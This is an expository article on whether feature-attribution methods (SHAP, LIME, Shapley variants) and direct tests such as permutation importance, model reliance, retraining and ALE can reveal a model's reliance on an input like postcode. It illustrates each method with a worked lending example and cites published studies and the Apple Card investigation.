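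One simulation study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network to each dataset. It then ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the rankings with the weights used to generate the outcome. Over 500 repetitions, the rank correlations were close to 1 for independent inputs. For correlated inputs, the medians were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. Inputs among the true top three often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

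These results should worry anyone who uses SHAP or LIME to find out what drives an outcome. They are weaker evidence about whether the scores describe the fitted models, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the scores with the process that generated the data. Suppose repayment really depended on income, but a lender's training run produced the model that ignores income. Interventional SHAP would correctly give postcode 0.25 and income 0, but that would count as an error in this comparison. Conditional SHAP would look better because it splits the credit between the two, even though the model doesn't use income.

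One could separate the two kinds of error by comparing the scores with what each fitted model does. This comparison would have been easiest for linear regression, whose coefficients can be read directly, but Cickovic and Serafino don't report making it.

Researchers often mix up the two questions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. In their simulations, the scores often failed to match the true effects even when the inputs were independent. One reason is that a SHAP score also depends on how far a case is from the average, as in the formula for linear models. Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing SHAP scores by this distance brought them closer to the true effects but didn't remove the problem.

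### Deleting a protected attribute

Deleting a protected attribute doesn't end a model's reliance on it if other inputs are correlated with it, as redlining shows. Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two equally large ethnic groups with the same incomes and payment histories, but 80% of group A and only 20% of group B live in the favoured postcode. As before, 60% of people have a steady income, wherever they live. The model never receives anyone's group, yet group A's average score is 0.072 higher (0.2 × 60% × 60 percentage points).

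If the auditor adds group membership as an extra column, interventional SHAP gives it a score of zero because the model's output doesn't depend on it. Conditional SHAP gives it 0.022 for a (1,1,1) applicant from group A, and postcode's score falls from 0.08 to 0.054. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in American health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it was correlated with the inputs the model used.

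They suggest that this could help detect hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute, but note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies. The correlation analysis is simpler and often clearer. In the example, the 0.072 gap comes from comparing two averages, whereas the 0.022 also depends on which other columns the auditor included. If group A also had higher incomes, conditional SHAP would also attribute that to group membership, and the score wouldn't show how much came through income and how much through postcode.

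Cickovic and Serafino cite the Apple Card as a real case. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. The model did not use sex as an input, so many people suspected that it was discriminating through other information.

The New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed data on nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through unequal outcomes (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, could also explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department, using factors such as income, debts and missed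 payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. The department did criticize the customer service and the lack of transparency.

The case is therefore not an example of proven discrimination by proxy. Later penalties don't change that, because *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, an enforcement page from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, concerns misleading statements to customers about financing and refunds.

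A check for proxies has to compare outcomes between groups as well as confirm that the model doesn't consider prohibited characteristics. The department did both, comparing outcomes for women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. This comparison can still miss proxies, because the credit characteristics it holds equal are the inputs that might act as proxies. If women had shorter credit histories because lenders had once refused them credit, a model could penalize short histories and still treat women and men with equal histories alike. The department acknowledges that financial variables often reflect past discrimination, but says that using them to predict default is lawful.

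Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB now takes the position that the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow claims based on unequal outcomes alone. The revised regulation took effect on July 21, 2026. An auditor should therefore state whether the standard being applied forbids only the direct use of an attribute or also unequal outcomes that arise through proxies.

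### Scoring groups of inputs

If correlated inputs share credit in arbitrary ways, one remedy is to score them together, as Cickovic and Serafino recommend. Jullum and colleagues provide a method that applies the usual Shapley formula with each group of inputs as one player. With 50 inputs in five groups, this requires about 35 trillion times fewer terms than scoring each input separately.

Treating postcode and sales district as one group solves the problem of the duplicated postcode, so the lender's limit works again. The group's conditional score for the (1,1,1) applicant is 0.08, the same as postcode's score before the lender added the second column.

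Grouping columns also helps when a table stores postcode as 50 yes-or-no columns. If interventional SHAP treats each column as a separate feature, it can keep the applicant's own postcode while filling in another person's, which produces an applicant with two postcodes. Scoring the columns as a group prevents this because SHAP then keeps or replaces all 50 together.

Adding up the scores of single inputs, a common shortcut, doesn't always give the group's score. Jullum and colleagues proved that the sum equals the group score if the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In simulations with ten inputs, the difference for linear models grew with the correlation. For a more complicated model, joint effects between groups produced large differences even when the inputs were independent.

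In the example with three models, the two versions of SHAP agree once income and postcode are put in one group. The group scores 0.25 under both versions for all three models. SHAP no longer separates the two inputs, so it no longer has to evaluate the model on applicants who never occur. But the group score is also less specific. The auditor wanted to know about postcode, and a model that uses only income would be expected to give the group the same score of 0.25.

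How much a group score can hide depends on which inputs are grouped together. Jullum and colleagues demonstrate their method on car-insurance data with 23 inputs in three groups. One group, "personal information", has 13 inputs, including gender, marital status, income and distance to work. For a single mother of four, this group raised the predicted chance of a claim more than the other two groups did. They find this unsurprising, because she drove 27 miles to work and two of her children drove. That may be why, but the score would look the same if the model had penalized her for being a woman or a single parent.

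They acknowledge that grouping can hide the contribution of a single input and that there is no standard way to choose groups, and they suggest trying several. For an audit of postcode, it makes sense to group all the columns that record location and leave income out. If location and income are still strongly correlated, the auditor again has to choose between interventional and conditional SHAP. No grouping can avoid that choice and still give postcode its own score.

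## Does a score near zero show that the model ignores an input?

Suppose the auditor is using interventional SHAP, and postcode has its own score. An exact nonzero score proves that the model responds to postcode for at least some combination of inputs, but a score of zero for one case proves very little about whether the model ignores it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* mentions a 2021 study of cancer trials in which researchers nevertheless took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

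### What a nonzero score proves

If changing an input never changes a model's output, the input's SHAP score is zero. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) lists this as the dummy property of SHAP. So if an input has a nonzero score, at least two cases differ only in that input and get different outputs. An auditor enforcing a total ban on a leaked patient ID therefore needs only a nonzero score to prove that the model depends on the ID.

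For a nonzero SHAP score to show that the model uses an input, the score must be exact or too far from zero for sampling noise to explain. It must also come from interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP gives nonzero scores to unused inputs that are correlated with used ones. LIME has no equally general guarantee. If its altered cases don't vary the inputs independently, its linear formula can give an ignored input some weight to make up for a poor fit elsewhere.

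Even an exact score doesn't show in which cases the model responds to the input. Those cases may be combinations of values that never occur, or they may involve other people, as with the nonzero postcode scores of applicants without a steady income.

The dummy property is also easy to misread. It guarantees that an ignored input scores zero, not that an input scoring zero is ignored. In the earlier model built on a ring of data, an input scored zero on every real case even though the output varied with it. That model took some engineering, so we need to know how general the problem is.

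### One score, opposite behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves a result about every method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference data. Linearity, in the paper's narrow sense, applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each input, and requires each input to get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties.

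A model with a single input shows why this causes trouble. Completeness then fixes the score entirely:

score = output for this case − average output over the reference data

Suppose the input is the number of years an applicant has lived at the same address, and the reference data are spread evenly from 0 to 10 years. The model returns 0.6 for an applicant with 5 years. Between 4 and 6 years, its output might be flat at 0.6, or it might climb steadily from 0.4 to 0.8. The average over that stretch is 0.6 either way. The stretch contains only a fifth of the reference data, so the score depends on the other four fifths:

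| Average output outside 4–6 years | Score if the model is flat near 5 years | Score if it rises near 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

We therefore can't tell from the score whether another year at the address would help this applicant. If we keep the model the same near the applicant and change it elsewhere, we can produce any score from −0.32 to +0.48 with outputs between 0 and 1, and any score at all without that limit. This is the main step of the proof. For models with more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues add up one-input functions of this kind and use linearity to set each score separately.

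Now imagine a user who sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model is flat or rising near the case. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly answers "flat" when it is flat, and sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly answers "rising" when it rises. Both refer to the model on which the user does worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

To see why, suppose a flat model and a rising model have identical scores. A user who answers "rising" with probability p on seeing those scores does so for both models, so sensitivity is at most p and specificity at most 1 − p. These add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves with 0.5 for each. A fixed threshold can do worse. A rule that flags any score above 0.02 in absolute value misses the rising model that scores 0 and wrongly flags the flat one that scores 0.2, so its sensitivity and specificity are both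 zero.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the input varies continuously around the case and some reference cases lie outside the neighborhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models includes models that behave as described near the case and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network whose output is made of linear pieces, satisfy the second assumption.

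### How often the sign misleads in a simple class

Scores can mislead even when the class of models isn't rich. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the one-input models f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the model's slope there, which determines whether a small increase in x raises or lowers the output.

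Take n = 2, and suppose that the reference values average 0 and their squares average m, a number between 0.5 and 1. Then

score = a(1 − m) − 1

slope = 2a − 1

If a is 1 and m is 0.75, the slope is +1 but the score is −0.75. The slope and score have opposite signs whenever a is between 1/2 and 1/(1 − m). Because 1/(1 − m) is more than 2, this happens for at least 28.6% of the models. For the general case, Bilodeau and colleagues put the share at more than a quarter and less than a half.

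Their proof assumes that the reference values average zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition. If the reference values averaged 0.8 and their squares averaged 0.7, the signs would disagree for only about 6% of the models. The calculation proves that the sign can often mislead in a very simple class of models, but how often depends heavily on the reference data.

### What happened with trained networks

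Neither result shows how scores perform on networks trained on real data. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset with different random seeds and explained each network's predictions on 20 test cases.

For each case, they moved one input up or down by as much as a tenth of its range and held the others fixed. This showed whether increasing the input raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output varied by more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted these two results at 40 different thresholds.

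SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests, and on the images every method was near chance. On the tabular data, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than guessing, but they also failed in many cases. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, so that the slope at a case is a good guide to what happens a little further away.

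The comparison was somewhat unfair to SHAP. The test of direction assumes that a positive score means increasing the input raises the output, which is wrong even for a linear model. If a linear model's output rises with income, an applicant with a below-average income still gets a negative score for income. If half the cases were below average, the sign would be right about half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published examples of people using scores this way, but an auditor can avoid the mistake by accounting for the input's distance from the average. The test of how much the output varies is closer to measuring reliance, so SHAP's poor results there are more worrying.

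LIME, however, had an advantage. Bilodeau and colleagues drew its altered cases from a narrow bell curve around the original, with a spread of about a third of each input's standard deviation. Their version therefore measured nearly the same small changes that defined the true answers. Its success is evidence for using a narrow LIME when the question is about small changes. The package's default method for tables, which uses bins and a wide kernel, might not do as well.

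### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns how a model behaves near one case, but a suspicion of over-reliance is usually about the whole model. The false alarms in the example are therefore less serious. A model that is flat near 5 years but returns lower scores elsewhere does use the number of years, and its attribution score of +0.2 correctly shows that.

The misleading zero is a bigger problem, but it disappears when the auditor scores more people. For example, if the model's output averages 0.6 overall and rises near 5 years, reaching 0.7 at 5.5 years, an applicant with 5.5 years gets a score of +0.1. With a single input, every score can be zero only if the output is constant. With several inputs, zeros on every combination that shuffling can produce show that the model ignores the input, but zeros on all the real cases do not, as in the ring example.

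The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that misleading pairs of models exist in a rich class, without showing how often training produces them. It leaves out several situations that matter to auditors:

- LIME is not complete and linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. LIME has its own ways of reaching zero, such as an unlucky kernel width.
- Linear models are too small a class. Their SHAP scores do reveal the coefficients, although a person whose value equals the reference average still gets a zero.
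- A yes-or-no input such as the lender's postcode has too few values for the proof to work.
- The proof covers only interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but haven't proved one.

Where the theorem applies, it is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the effects of small input changes from SHAP scores. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the model's slope at the case always shows the effect of a small enough change, and they suggest querying the model repeatedly for larger changes.

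### Can many explanations make up for one?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, take a broader approach. They imagine someone who knows what kind of model made a prediction and has seen the prediction. They set a low bar: an explanation is informative if it lets this person rule out at least one previously possible pattern of predictions on other cases.

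A near-zero interventional SHAP score doesn't show that a decision tree ignores an input if the tree can be of any depth and the inputs are continuous. The scores for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for points that share at least one exact value with that case. Other cases drawn from continuous data almost never do. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny leaf around each of those other cases and predict anything for them without changing the original case's scores. The same holds for any finite number of explained cases, so averaging a thousand explanations doesn't help.

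If the person knows that the tree's depth is limited, the scores become informative. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so it can't make separate exceptions for 100 people. A looser limit may not help, because the proof needs more sample points than leaves, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves.

This is consistent with the guarantee for shuffled data, because that guarantee requires the scores for all the combinations, whereas Günther and colleagues consider a finite sample of continuous data and ask what can be concluded with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could rule out models with high probability, which would be enough for most audits.

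They found that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, as long as every cell can occur. The lender's model is of this kind, with its eight combinations as the cells. But when two inputs always have the same value, all the data lie on the grid's diagonal, and the scores can again fail to rule out anything about real cases. The same problem arose when everyone with a steady income lived in the favoured postcode.

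These results hold even when whoever supplies the model and the explanation is honest. People can also deliberately build models that appear innocent when tested with these methods. Günther and colleagues still regard explanations as helpful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They don't think explanations support reliable conclusions in high-stakes decisions unless the recipient also knows that the model is simple enough.

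### Relevance as logicians define it

Misleading zeros also occur in models with two yes-or-no inputs, which are small enough to check by hand. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues have collected examples since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They argue that exact Shapley values can be zero for inputs that matter to a prediction and large for inputs that don't.

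Their criticism depends on what it means for an input to matter. Fixing certain sets of inputs at the case's values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. They call such a set an abductive explanation if removing any one input from it would break the guarantee. An input is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.8 or more. For the (1,1,1) applicant, a steady income and a favoured postcode together guarantee approval, because the score is at least 0.8 with or without a clean payment history. Every set of inputs that guarantees approval includes both. Income and postcode are therefore relevant to the approval, and payment history is irrelevant.

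Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example in which SHAP gets relevance exactly backwards. The model has two inputs, and all four combinations are equally common:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the case (1,1), the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees that output, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. The average output over the four combinations is 0.75. If SHAP fixes x1 first, the average rises to 1, a gain of 0.25. If it fixes x2 first, the average rises to 1.25, and fixing x1 then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The score for x1 is the average of this gain and loss, which is zero, even though changing x1 would raise the output to 1.5. The score for x2 is 0.25, even though changing x2 would leave the output at 1.

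Unlike the ring, this example involves no off-distribution inputs and no correlation. Létoffé and colleagues also built models with continuous inputs and gradually changing outputs that have the same fault, so the fault doesn't depend on the abrupt steps in the table.

### What a defender of SHAP can answer

One answer is that the zero is an average of the scores against each reference case, and those scores are informative. The score for x1 is +0.5 against (0,0), −0.5 against (0,1), and 0 against the two reference cases that already have x1 = 1. This spread would alert an auditor who looked at it. An auditor interested only in x1 could use (0,1) as the reference and get −0.5, which is exactly the difference x1 makes.

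In reply to a similar objection, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) report in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that their initial experiments with single reference cases found even more faults. This can happen in the example, where using (0,0) as the reference gives the irrelevant x2 a score of 1 and the relevant x1 only 0.5. A well-chosen reference helps because it turns SHAP into a test of one change, but an arbitrary reference may make the scores more misleading.

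Another answer is that a whole-model test would detect the model's use of x1. x1 also scores zero for (0,1), but it scores 0.5 for (1,0) and −0.5 for (0,0), so its mean absolute score over the four cases is 0.25. The example proves that a zero can mislead someone who wants to understand one prediction, but not that it would mislead an auditor who examined all the cases.

A defender of SHAP can also say that SHAP and relevance measure different things, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva find this unconvincing when an input that alone decides a prediction scores zero. They quote a 2010 paper in which Strumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of using Shapley values to explain models, promised that the scores would reflect any effect the inputs have on the output. The example refutes that promise, but not the more modest claim that SHAP divides the difference between a prediction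 and an average according to a fixed rule.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva examined a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, which has nine inputs and 768 possible cases. In 151 of those cases (19.7%), an irrelevant input had a larger score than a relevant one. They found the same problem in 17% of cases for a second published tree, and in 11.5% to 33.3% of cases for five classifiers they built from public datasets.

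These figures count disagreements with the logical definition of relevance, and they were calculated as if all combinations of values were equally likely, which is implausible for symptoms. Exact zeros for relevant inputs were much rarer. Huang and Marques-Silva report two cases in the meningitis tree, both involving the kind of area the patient lived in. In both cases, petechiae (small spots on the skin) alone settled the diagnosis. The definitions imply that the area could help to change the diagnosis only if the entries for petechiae, neck stiffness and vomiting changed too, so most people would not say that the model relied on the area for those patients.

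### Scores that respect relevance

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, blame the quantity that SHAP divides up and see nothing wrong with Shapley's rule itself. They keep the rule but replace the average output with

v(S) = 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

An input's corrected score is its Shapley value in this game, and it is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. In the two-input example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. For the lender's (1,1,1) applicant, the scores depend on what counts as the same prediction:

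| What has to stay the same | Income | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval with a cut-off of 0.8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Approval with a cut-off of 0.65 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A score within 0.05 of 0.9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first row, postcode gets as much credit as income, which is reasonable because this applicant would be refused the loan if either were lost. With the lower cut-off, postcode is still relevant, although changing it alone would leave the loan approved. In the last row, all three inputs have the same score, although removing the steady income would lower the output by 0.5 and removing the clean history would lower it by only 0.1. So the corrected scores are better than SHAP at showing whether an input can matter to a decision, but they don't measure how much the output changes, and an auditor couldn't use them to enforce a limit of 0.05 on postcode's effect.

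They can also be hard to compute, because checking a guarantee may require considering every combination of the other inputs. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes a similar obstacle for scores that rank the facts behind a database answer. For some queries, no fast algorithm can compute a score that separates relevant facts from irrelevant ones, unless P = NP.

For a complex model, the group's tool, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only against a sample of the model's answers. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and weights the top of the list most heavily. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which is hard to reconcile with the overlap for irises. Even where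 the overlap is low, it shows only that the tools measure different things.

Checking a sample also weakens the guarantee about zeros. The sample may be the model's training data, which may lack the combinations of inputs that would expose a reliance. Suppose again that everyone with a steady income lives in the favoured postcode and nobody else does, and take the model that ignores postcode. Among the lender's records, everyone in the favoured postcode gets at least 0.8, so postcode alone appears to guarantee approval. The corrected score for postcode is then 1/2, the same as for income, even though the model never uses postcode.

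## How can a suspected reliance be checked directly?

To see how an input affects a model's output, an auditor can change the input and run the model again. In the two-input example where SHAP gave a relevant input a score of zero, changing that input once moves the output from 1 to 1.5. Direct tests all change, shuffle or remove an input and measure the effect on the model's output or accuracy, so nobody has to decide how to divide credit among the inputs. But they don't all measure the same kind of reliance, and several create off-distribution inputs, as SHAP does.

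### Change the input and count the decisions

The simplest direct test is to change only the suspected input in a sample of real cases and compare the model's answers before and after. In the lender's mixed population, switching the postcode moves the scores of the 60% with a steady income by 0.2 and does not affect the other scores.

The number of decisions this reverses depends on where the lender sets its cut-off:

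| Lowest score approved | Applicants whose decision changes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 60% |

With a cut-off of 0.65, postcode affects the decision only for people with a steady income and no clean history, who score 0.6 in one postcode and 0.8 in the other. A count of zero therefore shows only that postcode makes no difference to decisions at the current cut-off, which the lender may change next month. The model may still use postcode to calculate the scores.

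If an input has many values, the auditor can plot how the output for one applicant changes as the input moves through its range. Hooker and Mentch call this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Averaging the curves over all applicants gives a partial dependence plot. For postcode, 40% of the curves are flat and 60% rise by 0.2, so the average rises by 0.12. Only the separate curves show which applicants are affected.

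Changing one input at a time can miss a reliance when another input can produce the same effect. Suppose the lender stores both a postcode and a sales district, and the model gives the bonus if either shows the favoured area. Changing only the postcode of someone who lives there has no effect, because the district still triggers the bonus. The auditor has to change both together to detect the reliance.

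The altered case may also be impossible, such as a pregnant man. SHAP averages possible and impossible cases into one score, but an auditor running the direct test can look at each altered row and set aside any combination that doesn't occur in the records. Hooker and Mentch similarly suggest marking the part of each ICE curve that real data support.

### How many queries are enough?

Checking a yes-or-no postcode input takes one extra query per applicant, but income has too many possible values to try them all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proved that SHAP scores can be no better than guessing about a model's behavior near a case, but it also gives a guarantee for testing that behavior directly. The tester holds the other inputs fixed, draws n values at random from a range of width δ next to the applicant's own value, and checks whether the output changes.

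The guarantee assumes that the output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere in the range, the chance of noticing is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

Because L limits how fast the output can change, an output that has moved by ε at one point must also differ from its original value over a stretch on either side, where random queries have a fair chance of landing. If the output never moves, the test never raises a false alarm.

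If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries find it 92% of the time. Testing several inputs jointly takes far more queries. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

In a real audit, nobody knows L. If the model can be ten times as steep, the same test on one input needs 57 queries to reach 90%. Decision trees jump from one value to another, so no finite L applies to them. The test also covers only the neighborhood of the chosen case. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model's output jumps at a threshold far from any observed case, methods that test only small changes will detect almost nothing, even though the model's predictions differ greatly on either side of the threshold. The auditor should therefore try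 large changes as well as small ones.

### Shuffle the input and measure the lost accuracy

None of these tests uses the true outcomes, so none of them shows whether the input helps the model predict. For that, auditors can use the model reliance of Fisher and colleagues, which is the expected loss with the input shuffled divided by the ordinary expected loss. We can calculate it for the lender's mixed population, assuming as before that the model's scores equal the true probabilities of repayment and that loss is squared error. The ordinary loss is 0.195. Shuffling gives half of the applicants the wrong postcode. For those with a steady income, the wrong postcode puts the score off by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to their expected loss. The average increase is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.012, so

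model reliance on postcode = 0.207 ÷ 0.195 = 1.06

The same calculation gives 1.42 for income and 1.03 for payment history.

The input determines whether anyone with a steady income gets a loan when the cut-off is 0.8, yet its model reliance of 1.06 seems harmless. The ratio is low because repayment is hard to predict. Most of the ordinary loss of 0.195 is uncertainty that no model could remove, and shuffling the input adds only 0.012. If the ordinary loss were only 0.012, the same increase would give a model reliance of 2. Fisher and colleagues mention that one could use the difference between the two losses instead of the ratio. An auditor should report both, because the ratio alone makes reliance look smaller whenever the outcome is noisy.

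A single random shuffle also adds noise. Fisher and colleagues avoid this by giving each applicant every other applicant's input value in turn, which takes 999,000 pairings for 1,000 applicants. A faster version splits the sample in half and swaps values between the halves, which takes only 1,000 pairings. Both methods give unbiased estimates of the shuffled loss.

### Equally accurate models can use different inputs

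Model reliance belongs to one fitted model. The three models from the discussion of correlated inputs show how little it may say about the task. They give every real applicant the same score, so they are equally accurate, with an ordinary loss of 0.175. But shuffling affects them very differently:

| Model | Reliance on income | Reliance on postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 1.49 | 1.06 |
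| Ignores postcode | 1.71 | 1 |
| Ignores income | 1 | 1.71 |

Fisher and colleagues therefore also define model class reliance. They choose a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model with acceptable accuracy. They then keep every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's, and report the lowest and highest model reliance among them. If the class contained only the three models above, the range for postcode would be 1 to 1.71.

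If the highest value in the range is close to 1, no accurate model in the class relies much on the input, and the lender can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is large, every accurate model in the class has to rely on the input, and a rule against using it will reduce accuracy. A range from 1 to 1.71 means that the lender's choice of model, rather than the task, determines how much postcode matters. A regulator could reasonably ask why the lender didn't choose the model that doesn't rely on it.

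The range can't be used to establish or rule out a particular model's reliance on the input unless the class contains a model that relies on it to the same degree. Fisher and colleagues had to assume this in their study of COMPAS. The range is also hard to compute. They worked out procedures for linear models and for kernel regression, a more flexible family, but described the problem as open for neural networks.

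### Shuffling and off-distribution inputs

Like interventional SHAP, shuffling has the weakness of ignoring the connections between inputs. To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula with ten inputs and known weights. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases and ranked the inputs by how much shuffling each one reduced accuracy.

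Both kinds of model ranked the two correlated inputs above the three others that had the same weight, and often above an input whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models trained on the same data ranked the inputs correctly. The error therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, which has to extrapolate when shuffling moves a case into a region without data.

However, even a simple formula can still give misleading importance scores if it contains joint effects. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to house prices in Boston. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large lots an importance of about 220, the largest of any input. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, it fell to about 0.72. SHAP was just as badly affected. One entry had an actual price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of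 dollars), but its SHAP score for the property tax rate was 448. The altered cases used to compute that score included one with a predicted price of −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

Hooker and Mentch recommend four alternatives:

- Conditional shuffling replaces the input with a value that fits the case's other inputs.
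- Dropping removes the input and trains a new model.
- Shuffling and retraining trains a new model on data in which the input is already shuffled, so the number of inputs stays the same.
- Conditional replacement and retraining trains a new model on data in which plausible values have replaced the input.

In their simulation, all four ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation. The choice also mattered in real records of hourly bicycle rentals, where temperature looked important when they shuffled it without retraining, but quite unimportant when they trained a new model on the shuffled data.

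Conditional shuffling needs a second model that predicts the suspected input from the others. Borgonovo and colleagues keep that prediction and shuffle only its errors. Shuffling the errors directly can still push a value outside its real range, so they first convert every input to its position on a bell curve, shuffle the errors there, and convert back. They proved that the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted inputs jointly follow a bell-curve distribution, which an auditor can't assume.

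These alternatives also measure something different. In the records where income determines postcode, the only postcode that fits an applicant's income is the one the applicant already has. Conditional shuffling therefore changes nothing and gives postcode a model reliance of 1 in all three models, including the one that uses postcode and ignores income. Ordinary shuffling distinguishes the three models, so the auditor faces the same dilemma as with interventional and conditional SHAP. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two approaches often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

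The effect is milder when the correlation is weaker. In the ten-input simulation, the correct conditional importance of each correlated input is 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the inputs are independent, even though the weights are the same. An auditor who used conditional importance to enforce a limit on reliance could pass a model that relies heavily on two correlated inputs. Hooker and Mentch consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle both correlated inputs together and then retrain the model.

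### Retrain the model without the input

Retraining the model without the input produces no impossible cases, because both models use only real combinations of values. It shows whether the lender would lose accuracy by giving up postcode, which is often what a manager wants to know.

Retraining a model without postcode doesn't show whether the present model uses postcode. If income can stand in for postcode, the new model may be as accurate as one that relied entirely on postcode. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models rather than describing either one.

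Retraining without an input gives a smaller number than shuffling it, even when the input has no proxies. In the lender's mixed population, income does not predict postcode. The best model without postcode therefore gives everyone with a steady income a score halfway between the two postcodes' scores, which is always wrong by 0.1. For these applicants, the original model with shuffled postcodes is wrong by 0.2 half of the time. With squared errors, the average loss rises by 0.006 for retraining and 0.012 for shuffling. Hooker and Mentch proved that, for linear models, dropping an input gives about half the importance that conditional shuffling does. A limit set for one test is therefore too strict or too lenient for the other.

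Retraining also requires the training data and the original procedure, which an outside auditor rarely has. Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so the auditor should train each version several times before treating a small difference as real.

### Accumulated local effects

For numeric inputs, there is a way to study the fitted model while staying close to the data. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects, or ALE. Suppose the suspected input is the number of years an applicant has lived at the same address. The method has four steps:

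1. Divide the range of years into bins, for example 0–5, 5–10 and so on.
2. For each applicant, change the years to the lower edge of their bin and then to the upper edge, keep everything else fixed, and record the difference in the model's output. Someone with 7 years gets a score at 5 years and another at 10.
3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest bin to the highest, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

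The changes are small, so most altered applicants remain plausible. A partial dependence plot would instead set every applicant to 40 years at the same address, including 20-year-olds.

Taking differences prevents a second error. Suppose the model uses only age and ignores years at the address. People who have lived somewhere for 30 years tend to be older, so their average score differs from that of new arrivals. A plot of average scores against years at the address would make it look as if the model uses years. The ALE curve is flat, because changing an applicant's years at the address doesn't change their score. For 1,000 applicants, ALE also takes only 2,000 queries, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points takes 50,000.

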